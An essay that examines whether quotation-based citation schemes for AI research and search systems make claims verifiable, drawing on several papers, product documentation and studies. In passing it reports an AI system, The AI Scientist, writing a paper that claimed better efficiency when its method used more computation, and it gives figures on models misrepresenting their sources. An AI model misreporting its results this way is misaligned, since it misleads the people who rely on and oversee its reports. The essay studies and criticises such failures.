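Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that developers should measure how long checking takes. Research agents can write a report in minutes, so the scarce resource is now the time that people need to check it. Under their definition, a research agent is auditable if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, its cited sources and a structured record that links the two. They propose four measures:

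- *provenance coverage*, the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source;
- *provenance soundness*, the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim;
- *contradiction transparency*, the share of conflicts among the sources that the system reports;
- *audit effort*, the average time an expert needs to verify a claim, measured on a representative sample.

A quotation check can contribute to coverage and should reduce audit effort, but it doesn't measure soundness or contradiction transparency. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of a paper written by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and reports on them. The system tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation, and the paper still claimed better efficiency, citing the accuracy as its main evidence. An exact quotation of the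 accuracy result would have passed the check. Rasheed and colleagues report that the people who found the problem spent hours tracing it through code and logs.

The proposal counts contradictions only among the sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent that finds the one favourable velorin trial and misses the other five has no contradiction to report. None of the four measures tests whether the sources are right, although the paper says elsewhere that a system should record how reliable its sources are. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't report an audit of its own.

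### What four schemes promise and what they check

Anthropic's current documentation says that its citations feature returns "the exact passages that support each claim". The passages are exact because the software copies them from the document, but the model chooses them, and the software doesn't check whether they support the claim. According to the same page, developers who extract data from documents should check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the feature guarantees neither. For a PDF, the feature gives the page range instead of the position of the words, and it can't cite a scan that has no extractable text.

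Other pages from the company describe the guarantee more narrowly. An earlier version of the documentation promises the valid pointers mentioned earlier. An Anthropic developer guide says the feature won't cite documents or locations that the developer didn't provide. The software can enforce both guarantees.

Anthropic's (2025) announcement of the feature used the heading "Trust by verification". It quotes the head of Endex, a company that builds AI for financial firms, as saying that the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" and increased references per response by 20%. This is a customer's account, with no description of how Endex counted. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how often the references supported the claims.

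Eve's *Quote Verification*, updated in April 2026, describes a feature that searches the files a lawyer has provided for each quotation and highlights in green the ones it finds. The page claims no more than this check can show. It says that green means Eve found the quotation in the source document, and that lawyers must still verify all results.

Eve doesn't process quotations shorter than 20 characters, because short phrases often occur in several places. This is sensible, but a few words can settle a question in a legal document. When a court dismisses a case "with prejudice", the plaintiff can't bring it again, and when it dismisses the case "without prejudice", the plaintiff usually can. Both phrases are under 20 characters, so if an answer quotes only the wrong phrase, the check won't catch the error. A lawyer who sees no highlight also has to work out whether the quotation wasn't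 in the document or was too short to process.

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) pursue the more ambitious goal of making verification trivial by training models to repeat text they have memorised from trusted sources. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to each question. A program measures what share of the 25-character strings in each answer appears in Wikipedia, and training favours the answers with the higher share. For Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, the average share on factual questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%.

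The paper argues that more quoting leaves fewer stretches of text for a reader to verify. But the same string can be true in one sentence and false in another. The 25-character string "was born in New York City" is true of many people with Wikipedia articles. If a model writes that Napoleon was born in New York City, the program can mark everything after his name as quoted. That leaves the reader only the word "Napoleon" to verify, although the error lies in applying the quoted words to him.

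The method also doesn't show readers where to find a quotation's source. The program uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can show that a string is probably in a collection but not which article it came from. The answers also contain no quotation marks or links. Zhang, Marone and colleagues leave source links to future work and acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

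The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* describes the least formal of the four schemes, but its scheme covers the most steps. It proposes that an AI system answer with an exact quotation from a primary source, enough context to interpret it, and the author's name. The reader could expand the quotation into the full document. A fast, cheap AI model would check the transcription, and for important questions a smarter one would look for evidence on both sides. The system would label its own inferences.

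The post's instructions for present use leave out the search for contrary evidence, since they tell the model to pick the single best source for each claim unless the user asks for a comparison. One commenter pointed out that the approach seems to work only when somebody has already written the fact down at the right level of detail. The post's author agreed, and conceded that people mostly want explanation and synthesis from language models.

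### "No invented quotations means no invented claims"

The software developer Simon Willison makes a modest version of this argument. He writes that a user who can confirm that quoted text came from the documents has "relatively robust protection against hallucinated details". This is plausible, because a model that makes up a court case or a drug dose will struggle to find a genuine passage that contains it.

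Some evidence supports him. In the clinical study, just under 2% of claims with a verified quotation had no support from it at all. Complete mismatches were much more common in *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems that could cite web pages in any form. The study put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten models and used an AI judge to compare 761,495 citations with the pages. About 31% of the citations misrepresented their source, and in most of these the page gave no basis for the statement. Having to produce a passage may therefore prevent the worst mismatches, but the comparison is loose because the clinical models received relevant guideline sections and the others had to search the web.

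Quote-Tuning also made its model more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of trick questions that GopherCite did badly on, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%. Part of the gain may come from caution, because the trained model gave slightly fewer informative answers and seemed more inclined to decline. GopherCite could quote any page that Google found, whereas Quote-Tuning rewarded quoting only from Wikipedia, which may explain why only Quote-Tuning helped.

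None of this shows that a genuine quotation makes the claim attached to it true or supported. After Quote-Tuning, 38% of answers were still untruthful. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 had a verified quotation for 98.0% of its claims but full support for only 37.1%, mostly because it added details that the quotation lacked. A model can also invent a detail and quote a genuine sentence about something related. The protection Willison describes works only if somebody compares the claim with the quotation and rejects the claim when they don't match.

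### "A reader can verify the answer at a glance"

In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues aim for quotations that let users verify an answer "without opening other documents". This can work for their system, which quotes only from guidelines by the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. Whoever chose those guidelines has already judged their reliability, and if a guideline sentence states the whole claim, a clinician can compare the two in seconds.

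A glance at a quotation shows a clinician only whether the quoted words support the claim. To find out whether the next sentence adds an exception, the clinician has to open the guideline. A clinician who rejected every claim that Opus 5's quotations supported only in part would also reject many good ones, because most of those claims appeared to have full support elsewhere in the guidelines.

Some claims can't be supported by a quotation at all. One example Menick and colleagues give in the GopherCite paper is the statistical claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Wikipedia contains everything needed to check this, but no sentence in it gives the answer. They suggest debate for negative claims, but think statistical claims need something stronger than debate.

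The same list covers contentious claims. A system might present one side of a dispute as the truth, or a majority opinion as a fact, and back it with an accurate quotation from someone who holds that view. At a glance, this looks the same as a quotation about a settled matter. The paper suggests that an opposing AI system could point out that the claim is disputed, but says a full solution will probably need research on society as well as on technology.

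### "Trust moves from the model to the source"

One argument is that a person who reads a guideline's own words no longer depends on the AI system, only on the guideline. This is right about the wording, because if the program checks the quotation against a faithful copy, a clinician doesn't have to trust the model's memory of what the American Heart Association wrote.

The clinician still depends on the system to choose the document and the passage and to write the claim. The investigators who wrote the sentence about velorin are answerable for what they reported about their own patients. If those patients all had diabetes and normal blood pressure, they said nothing about people with high blood pressure, and naming the investigators beside a claim about such people makes it look better founded than it is. The forum post's hope that every AI claim will come with a human who is responsible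 for it has the same weakness, because the person quoted is responsible only for the quotation.

Systems also differ greatly in the sources they choose. Seo and colleagues scored whether each source was a suitable type for its subject. A personal blog, for example, might suit a cooking question but not a medical one. About 27% of citations failed. For most models, the failure rate in areas such as medicine, law and finance was nearly double the rate elsewhere. The score covers only the type of publication, so the 27% doesn't measure how often sources are wrong. A medical blog can still be accurate, and an official page can contain errors.

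Models that chose suitable sources didn't always represent them accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations but cited unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. Most of the variation in these scores was between companies rather than between models from the same company, so the researchers suspected that the search systems behind the models caused the differences. This is tentative because the study covered only five companies, but if they are right, readers who think they are relying on the source are also relying on a search system they can't see.

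Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite relies on whatever pages Google returns, reliable or not, and they list errors in the sources first among its limits. They propose that AI systems should eventually help people judge a source's reliability, for example through debate. The overseer would then be relying on AI systems again, though on two that argue against each other.

### "More verified quotations mean more assurance"

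More evidence often justifies more confidence. If somebody lists the velorin trials before seeing the results, and a system then quotes the main finding of each, every additional positive trial makes it more likely that the drug works. More quotations also help when they cover claims that had no quotation, which would raise the coverage measure that Rasheed and colleagues propose.

The argument fails when the system decides what to quote. As the example with twenty passages showed, three favourable quotations picked from a large pool can provide almost no evidence. Menick and colleagues similarly warn that a study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. A second quotation from the same study doesn't help this reader.

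Seo and colleagues found that as the number of citations per answer grew, the share that misrepresented their source fell from 35% to 28%, but the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. Readers of answers with many citations also have more chances to see a bad one. Seo and colleagues estimate that up to 96% of users (in the paper's abstract) or up to 90% (in its introduction) would see at least one misleading citation.

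People nevertheless seem to prefer answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between answers from AI search systems, and estimated that irrelevant citations contributed almost as much to those preferences as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These were ordinary citations, and a visible quotation might make irrelevance easier to notice. But a developer that reports more references per response, as Endex did, has measured something that users like whether or not it helps them.

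### Where the overstatement lies

The GopherCite paper claims little more than it tested. It says that quotations give users "a qualitatively different level of trust", but the comparison is with answers that have no evidence, and its conclusion calls quotation one tool among several. The clinical study is also careful to report support separately from verbatim copying, and it says that neither shows a claim to be clinically correct. Its phrase about not opening other documents is too strong as a general promise, and its own results show that some models seldom meet it.

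*Verifiable by Design* overstates more than Anthropic's documentation does. Its experiments show that training can increase copying from Wikipedia and, for one model, truthfulness. They didn't test whether people verified the answers faster or more accurately, so the paper is inferring from the amount of copied text that verification becomes trivial. Anthropic's documentation overstates in its opening summary, but its technical details are accurate.

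With Eve, the text is accurate and any overstatement comes from the label. Contrary to the help page, "Verified" and a green highlight could suggest to a busy lawyer that the statement beside the quotation is correct. No one has published a test of how Eve's users read the highlight, but an experiment with ordinary citations gives some reason for concern. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

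Ding and colleagues also found lower trust when participants checked the citations. Reading a random citation might lower trust, but participants chose whether to check, and people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to do so. Many readers will judge an answer without opening any source, so the wording of the label matters. "These words appear in your file" would describe Eve's check more accurately than "verified".
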